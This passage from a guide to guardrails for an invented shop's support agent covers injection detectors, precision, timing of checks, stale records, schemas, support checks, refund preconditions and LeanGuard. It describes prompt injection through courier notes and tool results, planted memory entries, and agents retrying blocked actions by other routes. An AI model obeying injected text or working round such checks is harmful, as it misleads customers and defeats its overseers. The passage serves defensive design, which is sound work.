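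Detectors trained on injections caught far more. The best one that Shire and Kim trained could catch 98% of injections while blocking 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. But at its standard threshold, it blocked 31% of 872 harmless prompts on subjects such as security and system prompts. A higher threshold would not have fixed this, because many of the wrongly blocked prompts scored above 0.9. Training on 419 more harmless examples almost eliminated false alarms on prompts that Shire and Kim had written for the test, but the false alarm rate on prompts from public collections stayed at 31%.

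Tool results may be even harder to check, because they often arrive as structured data. When Shire and Kim wrapped harmless prompts in a data format, padded them with other text or gave them an official-looking opening, the same detector flagged 81% of them. Those prompts already contained security language, so it should flag a smaller share of ordinary order records. The shop should still measure false alarms on its own tool results, separately from customers' messages. It should also expect the detector to miss more attacks than it did in the benchmark, because the simulated attackers never adapted to it.

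If the detector flags a courier's note, the harness can drop the note and pass on the rest of the order record. Blocking the whole record would let anyone who can write in that field stop a customer from getting a refund.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the shop receives a million requests, of which 0.1% are bad, and its classifier catches 95% of the bad ones and blocks 1% of the good ones. These are good results for a classifier, but most of its alarms will be wrong:

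| | Requests | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 1,000 | 950 |
| Good | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,940 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms, or 8.7%, are right. This share is called precision, and it is low here because good requests outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1. Catching every bad request would raise precision only to 9.1%. To make half the alarms right, the shop would have to cut its false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.095%. At a rate of 0.05%, the upper limit in Anthropic's deployment, about two thirds would be right.

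The rarer attacks are, the larger the share of a detector's alerts that are false. The precision of Shire and Kim's best detector, meaning the share of its alerts that are right, falls from 89% when one input in ten is an injection to 7% when one in a thousand is. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines detectors that look for signs of an attack in an agent's whole run. One of them raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of runs were attacks. If only 0.1% were attacks, 0.4% of its alerts would be right.

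A second check on the alarms can greatly improve precision. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, 903 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain, for a precision of 90%. Real classifiers share some of their mistakes, so the gain will be smaller. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and their larger classifier agreed less with each other than two ordinary classifiers did, which helps explain why the combination worked well.

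The shop can also check fewer requests. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends concentrating checks on high-value decisions, where attacks are more common. Suppose 100,000 of the million requests ask for refunds, and these include 800 of the 1,000 bad ones. A classifier that checks only these requests raises 760 true alarms and 992 false ones, so its precision rises to 43%. But the shop now misses 240 bad requests instead of 50. This is reasonable only if the 200 bad requests it no longer checks can do little harm.

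Low precision is also a reason to choose a mild response. If the shop blocks every flagged request, it turns away 9,990 good customers to stop 950 bad requests. If staff review each alarm for €1, the shop pays about €11.50 for every bad request it catches. A cheaper option is to let the conversation continue but require approval for any refund the agent tries to issue in it, so that a customer who only wanted to know the opening hours won't notice a false alarm.

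### Running a check before the model or beside it

A blocking check finishes before the model starts, so the customer waits for both. A parallel check runs alongside the model, which shortens the wait, but the agent may act before the check finishes. *Guardrails*, in OpenAI's documentation for its agent software, states that input guardrails run in parallel by default and that the agent may already have run tools by the time one triggers. If the agent has already issued a refund, stopping it then does not reverse the refund. OpenAI's guide to guardrails and human review advises developers to use blocking checks when starting the agent would be too costly or risky.

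This fault is easy to miss in testing. If a check takes 80 milliseconds and the model needs a second to propose its first tool call, the check will nearly always finish first. On a busy day the check might take three seconds, and the refund would go through before the warning arrived.

The shop can start the check and the model at the same time and have the harness hold every refund or account change until the check returns a result. This keeps most of the time saved by running the two together. In OpenAI's software, a tool guardrail is a suitable place for this rule because it runs before each call to the tool. OpenAI notes that tool guardrails do not cover its hosted tools or built-in ones such as the command line.

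The names of OpenAI's guardrails can mislead a designer. Its "input guardrails" examine only the user's initial message. To screen text that a tool returns, such as a courier's note, a developer needs an "output tool guardrail", which can replace the tool's result before the model reads it.

### The age and origin of records

The checks described so far look for problems in the text. An outdated order record can pass them because it is well formed and contains no abusive language or instructions, so the harness also has to check the record's source and when somebody last confirmed it. Comparing two dates is easy, but making every database, stored copy and search index pass on a reliable date takes far more work.

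Agents that store facts over time often hold several versions of the same fact. In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) tested the effects of this with 468 real facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. A search for the most similar text ranked an outdated version first for 53% of questions. Sorting the two closest matches by date cut that to 5%, but the answering model still saw old and new versions together. Without dates in the text, the accuracy of one of the two models tested fell from 56% to 33% after the sorting. With the year shown beside each statement, both models answered about 95% of the questions correctly.

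Deleting the older version worked slightly better, as long as the software could match statements about the same fact. Simple name matching did this almost perfectly when every statement used the full name, but it failed on most facts when later statements used a short form. The shop can avoid this problem by matching records on the order number.

Some tools don't supply a date. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested AI search services from four companies, and only Anthropic's reported when it had fetched each page. With the other three, the testers couldn't confidently distinguish a stale answer from a wrong one. If a tool returns no date, the harness should treat the age of its results as unknown.

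How old is too old depends on how quickly the fact changes. Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, use a simple model in which a fact changes at a constant average rate λ. The chance that it still holds after time *t* is then e^(−λ*t*). If an order's status changes once a day on average, a record can be about 14 minutes old before the chance that it is still correct drops below 99%. For a returns policy that changes once a year, the limit is almost four days. (These rates are invented, and real orders change mostly during working hours.)

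Merimi and colleagues also divide the age of a record at the moment of action into two parts: the time from its last verification to the decision, and the time from the decision to the action. A fresh lookup shortens only the first part. In one of their tests, three models made 75 decisions with perfect evidence but received no updates afterward. Each was right 36% of the time, exactly the share of decisions that later events did not overturn. The researchers had deliberately made such reversals common.

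A text's source matters because a record can cause an agent to act without justifying the action. Wang and colleagues give the example of a false item in an agent's memory. The harness can label each piece of text with its source and accept only the payment system as evidence of what a customer paid. If a customer writes that a clerk promised a refund, the agent has a reason to look for a record of the promise, but no proof that the clerk made it.

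### A polite request and an outdated record

Suppose a customer phones the shop at 9 a.m. about a torn jacket, and a clerk refunds the €80. The agent's order lookup reads a copy of the live database that the shop makes at 1 a.m. every night. At 3 p.m. the customer's husband, who shares the account and doesn't know about the call, writes that the jacket arrived torn and politely asks for a refund.

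The customer's message is short, comes from a signed-in account, concerns a real order and contains no card number, abuse or injection. The request is honest, so every check on the text correctly lets it through. But the order record is out of date and shows no refund. If the record carries the time of the nightly copy, an age check will catch the problem. If the lookup instead stamps each record with the time of the query, a 14-hour-old record appears to be seconds old, and the model proposes a second refund.

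A correct timestamp would solve only part of the problem. If the clerk issued the refund while the model was still working on its answer, even a record from the live database would be out of date when the second payment ran. To stop that payment, the shop needs a precondition check against the payment system.

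## Checks after the model: false, unsupported or malformed output

An output check can test whether the output is well formed, whether its reader may see it, and whether the company's records support it. These tests do not replace one another. In the invented shop, each of these drafts fails only one of them:

| Draft | Well formed? | Permitted? | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refund instruction with the amount as "eighty euros", where the payment program needs a number | No | Yes | Yes |
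| A reply that correctly gives another customer's address | Yes | No | Yes |
| A reply that promises a 60-day return period when the policy allows 30 days | Yes | Yes | No |

The shop can mostly reuse its input checks, such as the abuse classifier and the card-number mask, to judge whether a reply is permitted. Ordinary code can also compare every name and address in the reply with the signed-in customer's record. The shop may want to forbid some kinds of statement, such as offers of compensation. Checking whether the reply's claims are supported takes the longest, so it should come last.

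### What a schema can guarantee

When a program will read the output, the model usually writes it in JSON, a text format made up of named fields and their values. A schema specifies which fields are required and what each may contain. For a refund, the shop's schema could require a five-digit order number, an amount between €0 and €180, and a destination that is either "card" or "store credit". Schema validation checks the output against the schema. If the amount is missing or the destination is "cash", the harness rejects the instruction and asks the model for a new one.

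Some providers enforce the schema while the model is writing. According to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, the feature keeps a model from omitting a required field or using a value outside the permitted list. OpenAI's older JSON mode guarantees only that the output is valid JSON, so fields can still be missing. Structured Outputs also lets software recognise a refusal, so the harness doesn't treat it as data.

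A valid instruction can still name the wrong order. Suppose a customer has two €80 orders, 48213 for a torn jacket and 48231 for a coat she likes. An instruction to refund order 48231 passes validation because the order number has five digits and the amount and destination are allowed. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that nearly all models can produce valid JSON, but the best one got only 83.0% of the values right when the source was text, and 23.7% when it was audio. *LLMStructBench* (2026), which also scores structure and values separately, found that different prompting strategies shift errors between the two. A team that rewrites its prompt until nothing fails validation may therefore have replaced format errors with wrong values that validation doesn't catch. In the example, the shop's rule that staff handle refunds when several orders match would prevent the wrong refund.

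A strict schema can cause a mistake. If the order number is required and the model can't tell which order the customer means, it still has to put something in the field. The schema should therefore accept "unclear" as a value, and the harness should ask the customer when the model returns it.

### How often models guess

A model that lacks an answer can say so, which researchers call abstaining, or it can guess. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of both factual recall and the ability to recognise gaps in it. They work at Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, and their original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the current version's "hallucination rate" as:

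incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate is a share of the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, not of all its answers. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, gives 4 partial answers and declines 16. Its hallucination rate is 20 ÷ 40, or 50%, although it gave wrong answers to only 20% of the questions.

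Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports November 2026 rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports October rates of 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the share of questions a model gets right minus the share it gets wrong. With that score it is possible to work out the missing figures for four models:

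| Model | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% |

Fable answers the most questions correctly, but when it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time instead of declining. Out of 100 questions, it gives 21 more right answers than Carbon and about 7 more wrong ones. Carbon is the better choice only if a wrong answer does at least three times as much harm as a right answer does good. A low rate of answering wrongly instead of declining is, by itself, weak evidence that a model is useful. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, and a model that declined every question would score 0%.

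Models have probably improved since the test first appeared, when all but three were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Other evaluations also define hallucination differently. For example, *HalluScoring 2026* (2026) counts a wrong answer as an ordinary error rather than a hallucination if the model expressed doubt about it.

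The shop's agent has the returns policy to work from, so it should guess less often than these rates suggest. Its situation is most like the test when a customer asks about something the policy doesn't cover. If the policy search finds no relevant passage, the harness can send a prewritten reply and pass the question to staff, rather than leave the decision to the model.

### One policy answer, claim by claim

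A signed-in customer asks whether she can return a pair of boots. The order record shows that she paid €60 for them in a sale. The shop's policy contains two relevant passages: "Customers may return unworn items within 30 days of delivery" and "We refund sale items as store credit." The agent drafts this reply:

"Yes, you can return the boots within 30 days of delivery. We'll refund €60 to your card within five working days."

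The support check first splits the draft into claims that can each be true or false independently. The second sentence contains three claims, so judging it as a whole would either let an error through or reject a correct amount. The check then looks for the source passage relevant to each claim, tests whether the passage supports it, and decides what to do.

| Claim | Closest source | Verdict | Action |
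|---|---|---|---|
| The customer has 30 days from delivery | Policy on returns | Supported | Keep |
| The refund is €60 | Order record | Supported | Keep |
| The money goes to her card | Policy on sale items, with the order record | Contradicted | Rewrite as store credit |
| It arrives within five working days | None | Not found | Delete |

The third claim needs two sources, because the policy alone doesn't show that these boots were in the sale. A check that looks up only one passage per claim could miss the error.

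The table also misses the draft's failure to say that the boots must be unworn, because a support check tests only what a draft contains. The shop can add a rule that any answer about returns must state this condition. The corrected reply is: "You can return the boots within 30 days of delivery if you haven't worn them. Because they were in the sale, we'll refund the €60 as store credit." The check should run again on this version, since a rewrite can introduce new errors.

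If the check can't determine whether a claim the customer needs is true, the agent should decline to answer that part and answer the rest. For example, if she had asked when the credit would arrive, the agent could have explained the return and said that staff would confirm the date.

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) describes a check of this kind and compares three repairs: deleting an unsupported claim, replacing it with text from the source, and rewriting it. One draft stated that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", but the source supported only the 15 years. The claim splitter had treated this as one claim, so deletion also removed the supported half, while rewriting kept it. Replacement sometimes failed badly, as when it swapped a claim about a restaurant's ambiance for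 a sentence about the menu.

### How reliable support checks are

Mulakkayala and colleagues tested their system on 2,700 answers in which people had marked the unsupported passages. A first model flagged 916 of the answers as suspect, and a second scored each claim in those 916 against the source. Among the claims the researchers could match to the human labels, the second model missed 171 of the 1,206 unsupported ones, a false-negative rate of 14%, and wrongly flagged 1,549 of the 5,715 supported ones, a false-positive rate of 27%.

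Errors on single claims add up over a whole answer. If a check wrongly flags 5% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag at least one claim in 37% of correct answers with nine claims. The flagged answers in this study averaged about nine claims, and the system edited 83.5% of those that people had marked as clean. The models were older open ones, so a current model should make fewer mistakes, but long answers will still be wrongly flagged more often than short ones.

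A checker can reduce errors even when many of its flags are wrong. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that checks answers against heart-disease guidelines and corrects them when the checker flags an error. Only about half of the flags were right. But the first drafts contained 284 confirmed hallucinations, and after correction 32 final answers, or 1.7% of the total, still had a genuine error.

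That checker mostly flagged claims whose wording had changed a threshold or the scope of a recommendation. The same problem arises in a shop, where "within 30 days of delivery" and "within 30 days of purchase" look nearly identical but can give different deadlines.

Missing support is harder to notice than contradiction. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of New York court decisions and asked whether each decision supported, refuted or did not mention a claim about it. They had generated the 3,396 claims with a language model, altering many of them to be subtly wrong. The models accepted 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted, but 15.4% of those it did not mention. The best model wrongly accepted 3.5% of all the bad claims, and the worst accepted 19.2%. Demir and Canbaz had also used the best model to extract their example claims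 from legal briefs, which may have given it an advantage.

The hardest claims showed that models sometimes made these errors because they relied on outside knowledge. One claim described a traffic offence as leaving the scene of an accident, but the decision gave only the offence's section number. The description was legally accurate, and most models marked it as supported because they already knew the law. A checker could make the same mistake with "within five working days" in the boots reply, since many shops do pay refunds that quickly.

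To stop the checker from approving claims purely from general knowledge, the harness can require it to copy out the passage that supports each claim, then use ordinary code to confirm that the passage exists in the source. If the checker can't produce one, the harness marks the claim as not found. A passage that exists in the source may still be irrelevant to the claim.

### Four ways to test a claim

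Designers can build the test itself in several ways, and many systems combine them.

| Method | How it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval-based check | Software finds the closest passages and compares their numbers, dates and names with the claim | The search misses the right passage, or the words match but the meaning differs |
| Second model as judge | Another model reads the source and decides whether it supports the claim | It accepts plausible additions, and may share the first model's mistakes |
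| Repeated sampling | The model answers the same question several times and software looks for disagreement | The model gives the same wrong answer every time |
| Formal rules | Staff write the policy as conditions, and code tests the claim against them | Nobody wrote a rule for the question, or software misreads the draft |

A retrieval-based check uses little enough compute to run on every reply. It would flag "five working days" because the policy contains no such period. It might miss the error about the card if another policy passage mentions card refunds for full-price items. Mulakkayala and colleagues used a similar comparison to check their own repairs, rejecting any edit that introduced a number, date or name absent from the source.

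A judge can tell store credit from a card refund, but its verdicts need testing against human ones. Mulakkayala and colleagues had three models judge the repaired answers. All three ranked the repairs in the same order, but one found unsupported content in 65% of the rewritten answers and another in 98%. Using several judges may help if they make different mistakes. In Demir and Canbaz's test, at least three of the seven models got each of 290 claims wrong, but all seven got only eight wrong.

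Repeated sampling needs no source document. If five attempts at the same question give return periods of 14, 30, 30, 60 and 90 days, the model is probably guessing. The method multiplies the computation needed for each answer, and it can't detect a mistake that comes from a document the model reads every time. The shop has a written return policy, so comparing the answer with that policy would help more.

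Formal rules always give the same result for the same facts. The shop could write a rule that the return deadline is 30 days after delivery, and another that refunds on sale items go to store credit. But software still has to extract the deadline and refund destination from the agent's sentence, and the 83% accuracy in *The Structured Output Benchmark* suggests that this step will sometimes fail. For the few facts that matter most, such as the return deadline, the shop can avoid extraction by having code calculate the value and insert it into a fixed sentence, so the model never writes it.

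### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A wrong policy statement can bind the company that publishes it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, ordered the airline to pay for an error by its website's chatbot.

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied in time, but the airline's policy excluded requests made after the trip. The chatbot's reply included a link to the page with the correct policy.

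Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal held the airline responsible for "all the information on its website" and found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another. A link to the correct policy, or a note advising customers to verify the answer, is therefore a poor substitute for a correct one.

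The airline had to pay C$812.02: C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. The amount is small, and a small-claims decision does not bind other courts, but a chatbot can repeat an error to everyone who asks. Damages of the same size for 1,000 customers would total about C$650,000.

A schema would not have caught the mistake, because the reply was ordinary text, and neither would a filter for harmful content. A support check against the linked page would have had a good chance of catching it, because the page contradicted the reply and contradictions are the easier kind of error to detect. A formal rule that applications must come before travel would also have worked. Repeated sampling would have helped only if the chatbot's answers varied.

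Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was. It may have used prewritten answers, which the airline could have compared with its policy before any customer saw them. Such a check would have failed if it had used the same incorrect text that produced the reply.

### When the source document is wrong

A support check tests whether an answer agrees with a document, not whether the document is true. Suppose the shop shortens its return period from 60 days to 30 but forgets to update one help page. If the agent and the check both use that page, an answer promising 60 days passes. If the agent gets the correct period from another page but the check uses the outdated one, the check may change the answer from 30 days to 60.

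A more capable checker wouldn't solve this, because it would just apply the wrong page more accurately. The shop has to decide which document is authoritative, who keeps it up to date, and when each rule takes effect. The agent, the check and the public help pages should all take their facts from that document.

The shop can also run a support check on its own documents. Each night, software could split the help pages into claims and compare them with the authoritative policy. This doesn't delay customers, and staff can examine every conflict before the agent repeats a wrong claim. When a customer reports a wrong answer, staff should also find and correct the passage that supported it, because otherwise the agent will give the same answer again.

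If a customer has already relied on the outdated page, the shop may have to honour it. The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for both its static pages and its chatbot, so showing that a chatbot's answer matches a published document is a weak defence when the document is wrong.

### The cost of needless refusals

Deletion is the safest repair for avoiding false statements, but it loses more useful content than any other repair. In Mulakkayala and colleagues' study, deletion cut the share of answers with unsupported content by 39 percentage points, as scored by the main judge, compared with 28 for rewriting. But it kept only 64% of the text, while rewriting kept 80%. They point out that any system can improve its score for unsupported content by deleting more.

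The shop therefore has to count good answers that it withholds as well as bad ones that it sends. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 policy answers are wrong. The check catches 43 of these and wrongly objects to 95 of the 950 correct answers. The agent declines all 138, and a clerk answers them for €1 each. (These figures are invented.)

| Loss from a wrong answer | Total cost without the check | Total cost with the check |
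|---|---|---|
| €20, such as a wrong promise of a refund | €1,000 | €278 |
| €2, such as wrong opening hours | €100 | €152 |

The check is worth running if a wrong answer costs more than about €3.20. The real threshold is higher, because this figure leaves out the annoyance of customers who had to wait for a clerk after asking a simple question. The shop should run the full check on answers about money, deadlines and eligibility, and use a fixed sentence for its opening hours. It can also replace many of the refusals with a rewritten answer that passes a second check.

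### Checking text before the customer sees it

Many chat systems stream their replies, showing each word as soon as the model produces it. Streaming makes the wait feel shorter, but if a check runs only on the finished reply, the customer may have read the promise of a card refund, and perhaps taken a screenshot, before the harness withdraws it. Moffatt's evidence included a screenshot of the chatbot's answer.

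The simplest solution is a blocking check, with a message that the shop is looking up the policy while the customer waits.

A faster option is to check and release the reply one sentence at a time, so the customer can read the first sentence while the model writes the next. But a later sentence can change the meaning of an earlier one. "You can return the boots" may pass the check by itself, and the customer may stop reading before "They must be unworn" appears. The harness should therefore check and release a promise together with its conditions.

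The shop can stream greetings and general advice about shoe sizes, where a mistake does little harm. It should hold any passage that mentions a refund, a deadline or a customer's personal details until the checks have passed. The harness should choose between streaming and holding before the first word appears, based on the customer's question and which records the agent has opened. If the agent has opened an order record, the harness should hold the whole reply.

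## Rules enforced on actions: permissions, preconditions and placement

A refund call is easier to check than a free-text reply because it contains only an order number, an amount and a destination, which ordinary code can compare with the shop's records. The harness holds the call until the check is complete. In AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the gateway checks calls outside the agent's code, so changing the model or prompt doesn't change the rules.

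To decide on a call, the code needs to know:

- who is asking, according to the login session
- which tool the agent wants to use
- which arguments it has supplied
- what the records show now
- what has already happened, such as an earlier refund or the customer's confirmation

Read-only tools need rules too, because in most of the violations that Zhao and Lin traced in DeputyBench, an agent opened a record too early.

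### The shop's refund rule

In pseudocode, the invented shop's rule could look like this (the €300 daily total is also invented):

```
RULE for refund(order_number, amount, destination)

customer = the account signed in to this session
order    = the live payment record for order_number

REFUSE if any value is missing or unreadable

REFUSE unless all of these hold:
    order.customer = customer
    today - order.delivery_date <= 30 days
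    amount > 0
    amount <= order.paid - order.refunded
    destination = order.refund_method
    no refund on this order is still in progress

SEND TO STAFF if any of these holds:
    amount > €180
    amount + customer's other refunds today > €300
    the customer has another recent order for the same amount

OTHERWISE pay
```

Suppose the agent proposes to refund €80 on order 51907 to the customer's card. This is fine if nobody has refunded the order yet. But a clerk may have already refunded it by phone, and the agent may have seen only last night's copy of the record.

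| Condition | Good call | Bad call |
|---|---|---|
| The order belongs to the signed-in customer | Yes | Yes |
| Delivery was at most 30 days ago | Yes, 12 days | Yes, 12 days |
| The amount is no more than what remains to refund | Yes, €80 of €80 | No, €80 of €0 |
| The destination matches the order | Yes, card | Yes, card |
| No other refund is in progress | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Pay | Refuse |

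The two calls are identical, so no inspection of their text could separate them.

The rule doesn't verify that the jacket is torn, so a customer who lies about that may still get a refund, but can't get back more than the price or send the money to a stranger's card.

### Precondition checks

The line that stopped the bad call is a precondition check. Building one takes four steps:

1. Name the belief that the action depends on. For the refund, it is that the shop still owes the customer at least €80 on this order.
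2. Read the fact again from a trusted record. Here that is the live payment record, not the nightly copy or anything in the conversation.
3. Bind the action to that exact record and its version, which is a number that goes up whenever somebody changes the record.
4. Refuse if the record has changed by the time the action runs.

The belief is often hard to name because nobody has stated it. A designer can find it by imagining a call that looks correct but would do harm, then asking which fact makes it harmful. For a tool that deletes storage, that fact might be that a live system also uses the volume.

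For the second step, *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that takes a fresh snapshot of the company's database before it decides on each call. Text inside a tool result never counts as evidence, so a planted note saying that the customer has already agreed doesn't affect the decision. When an action needs the customer's confirmation, LeanGuard binds the confirmation to the exact action, its arguments and the state of the records at that moment, and the agent can use it only once. If a customer agrees to exchange a jacket for a larger size, the agent can't reuse that answer to exchange it for a more expensive one.

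### The gap between checking and acting

Even a fresh reading can be out of date by the time software acts on it. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Language models lengthen the delay between check and action because they take time to reason. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes agents that read a web page, spend seconds or longer choosing an action, and then apply it to a page that may have changed.

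*Mind the Gap* (2025) was the first study devoted to this problem in language-model agents, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). *Mind the Gap* combined rewritten prompts, monitoring and merged tools, which cut the share of runs with the flaw from 12% to 8%. One of the rewritten instructions was to confirm the facts immediately before acting. That shortens the gap, but the facts can still change between the confirmation and the action.

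A conditional write closes the gap by making the check part of the change:

```
UPDATE orders
SET    refunded = refunded + 80
WHERE  order_number = 51907
AND    refunded + 80 <= paid
```

The database tests the last line and updates the record in one step, so no other change to that record can come between the test and the update. If the clerk's refund arrives first, the condition is false and the database changes nothing.

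Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared separate checks before writing with conditional writes on 16 operations, such as deleting a file or granting someone access. They deliberately changed the records at the worst moment. Five of the 11 test conditions contained a harmful change, and the separate check missed it every time, so software that checked first and then wrote made an unsafe change in 45.5% of trials, the same share as software that didn't check at all. Conditional writes made no unsafe changes.

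The risk is much smaller when changes arrive at random. Under that condition, Zheng and colleagues found that checking before writing was unsafe in at most 0.2% of attempts, while writing without a check was unsafe in 66.0% of attempts in one busy setting. But a fraudster can deliberately send two refund requests at the same instant.

### Which changes should stop an action

The fourth step, refusing if the record has changed, can be too strict. If a courier adds a note to the order, its version goes from 17 to 18 and a version check would block the refund, even though the shop still owes the customer €80. A check on the amount owed would let the refund through.

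In tests by Zheng and colleagues, a version check blocked 80% of actions after a harmless or irrelevant change, while a check on the relevant facts blocked none. Across all trials, agents safely completed 38.1% of actions with the version check and 74.4% with the check on facts.

However, a check on facts covers only the facts somebody listed. Zheng and colleagues also tested five hazards outside their lists, such as an expired approval, and the check on facts missed all five. The version check caught three because those hazards changed the record. The shop should therefore check facts for refunds, which are frequent and limited in cost. For deactivating an account, which is rare, it can use the version check and accept that the agent sometimes has to start again.

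Both checks missed the two hazards that changed a different table of the database. The same thing could happen if a customer places an order while the agent is deactivating the account, because the new order doesn't alter the account record. Adding a search for open orders to the conditional write helps only if the order is already in the database when the write starts. In a similar test by Zheng and colleagues, such a search failed every time the two operations overlapped. Making both operations lock the same record first solved the problem, because one then had to wait for the other. This raised the median time for a deletion from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. But the lock works only if every program that creates orders uses it, including programs separate from the agent, such as the checkout page.

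The harness should keep the version number instead of asking the model to repeat it. One small model, Phi-4-mini, gave the wrong number in 43.7% of its proposals. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version, so the check passed when it should have failed. Across three models, these accidental matches let unsafe changes through in 4.9% of decisions, compared with none when the harness kept the number.

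Permissions can also change between the check and the action. When the permission was in a separate system and somebody could withdraw it after the check, 9.1% of trials ended in an unsafe change. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) argues that an approval must cover the exact action and still be valid when that action takes effect. In 12 of the 17 security advisories it examined, which covered three products, an action went beyond what was approved. In the other five, an approval stayed in force after a change that should have cancelled it, such as a rewritten script. The system in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) logs the policy version, the records it read, the decision and the outcome together to make such cases traceable.

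### Payments outside the shop's database

A conditional write can't cover the payment itself, which happens in another company's system, so the shop can record a reservation before it sends the payment. The conditional write marks €80 of the order as claimed, the refund tool sends the request, and the harness records whether the request succeeded, failed or got no answer.

If there is no answer, the harness has to keep the reservation and find out what happened before anyone tries again. LeanGuard, by Sankar and colleagues, follows this rule and never automatically repeats an action whose outcome is unknown. *CoAgent* (2026) explains why repeating can be dangerous. Setting an address to the same value twice does no harm, but repeating a request to create an entry, such as a refund, creates a second one. Many payment services accept a unique reference, called an idempotency key, with each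 request and treat a second request with the same key as a repeat.

### What to tell the agent after a refusal

Agents retry blocked actions more often when the refusal doesn't say which condition failed. Zheng and colleagues blocked actions that had become unsafe and varied the explanation. When agents were told only that the version had changed, and could consult a possibly outdated copy of the record, they retried the unsafe action after 48.2% of blocks. When the message gave the failed condition and its current value, they retried after 1.6%.

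For the refused refund, the harness could therefore return "The shop refunded this order in full at 9 a.m.; €0 remains", which the agent can also pass on to the customer. *Agentao* (2026) adds an instruction not to attempt the refused action by another route. The message only makes another attempt less likely, so the check still has to run on every attempt.

### LeanGuard and what a proof covers

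Sankar and colleagues wrote LeanGuard's rules in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. LeanGuard allows a call only if a rule permits it, it meets every applicable requirement, and no prohibition applies to it. If a necessary fact is missing, LeanGuard refuses the call. Sankar and colleagues proved that, for every possible history of earlier events, LeanGuard allows a call only if the written policy allows it.

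The tests of LeanGuard used the retail, airline and telecom settings of τ²-bench and five Qwen models, none larger than 27 billion parameters. Without a guard, the agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. With LeanGuard they carried out none. This was guaranteed, because the software runs only calls the policy allows.

The rules' effect on task completion is more informative than the zero result. When LeanGuard explained its refusals, agents completed 70.9% of tasks, compared with 72.7% without a guard, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But in retail, the setting closest to the shop's, completion fell from 73.9% to 66.0%. It rose slightly in the other two settings. One retail rule, which let the agent modify each order only once, was stricter than the benchmark's policy and may explain part of the drop.

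A second benchmark, DTap, tests agents against direct attacks in the user's prompt and indirect attacks in material they read. LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9% and of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%. However, agents in this test could read records but not change them, so their success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The results mostly reflect this restriction. In areas such as telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely required changing records, the success rate on those tasks did not fall.

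The 289 attacks that still succeeded involved no call that changed a record. The harm was in the reply, such as a false bill amount, which only an output check could catch.

The proof depends on accurate records, on every important call passing through LeanGuard, and on the software interpreting the customer's confirmation correctly, but it doesn't cover any of these. In one test conversation, the software recorded an approval without the payment limit the customer had set.

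The rules also have to express what the company meant. A language model drafted LeanGuard's 45 rules for τ²-bench and people corrected them, but no proof can show that they found every mistake. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a rule that limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the code requires an amount below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. A proof that the gateway enforces this code would not reveal the mistake. Neither would the test call in AWS's *policy integration*, a refund of 750 that the gateway should deny, because that amount is over the limit under either reading. The shop should therefore test its own rule at exactly €180 and exactly 30 days.

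### Decision Gate: code with a model's judgement

Some conditions aren't recorded in any database, such as whether the customer asked for the change. JevAct, the decision gate in *Think Before You Act* (2026), checks these conditions as well as the records. Before deployment, a large language model turns the company's policy into Python functions and a list of yes-or-no questions. When the agent proposes a change, the functions check the records and a small model answers the questions from the conversation. If the gate finds a problem, it sends the proposal back with an explanation.

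To see which part mattered, the researchers ran 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench once in each configuration, with GPT-4.1 as the agent:

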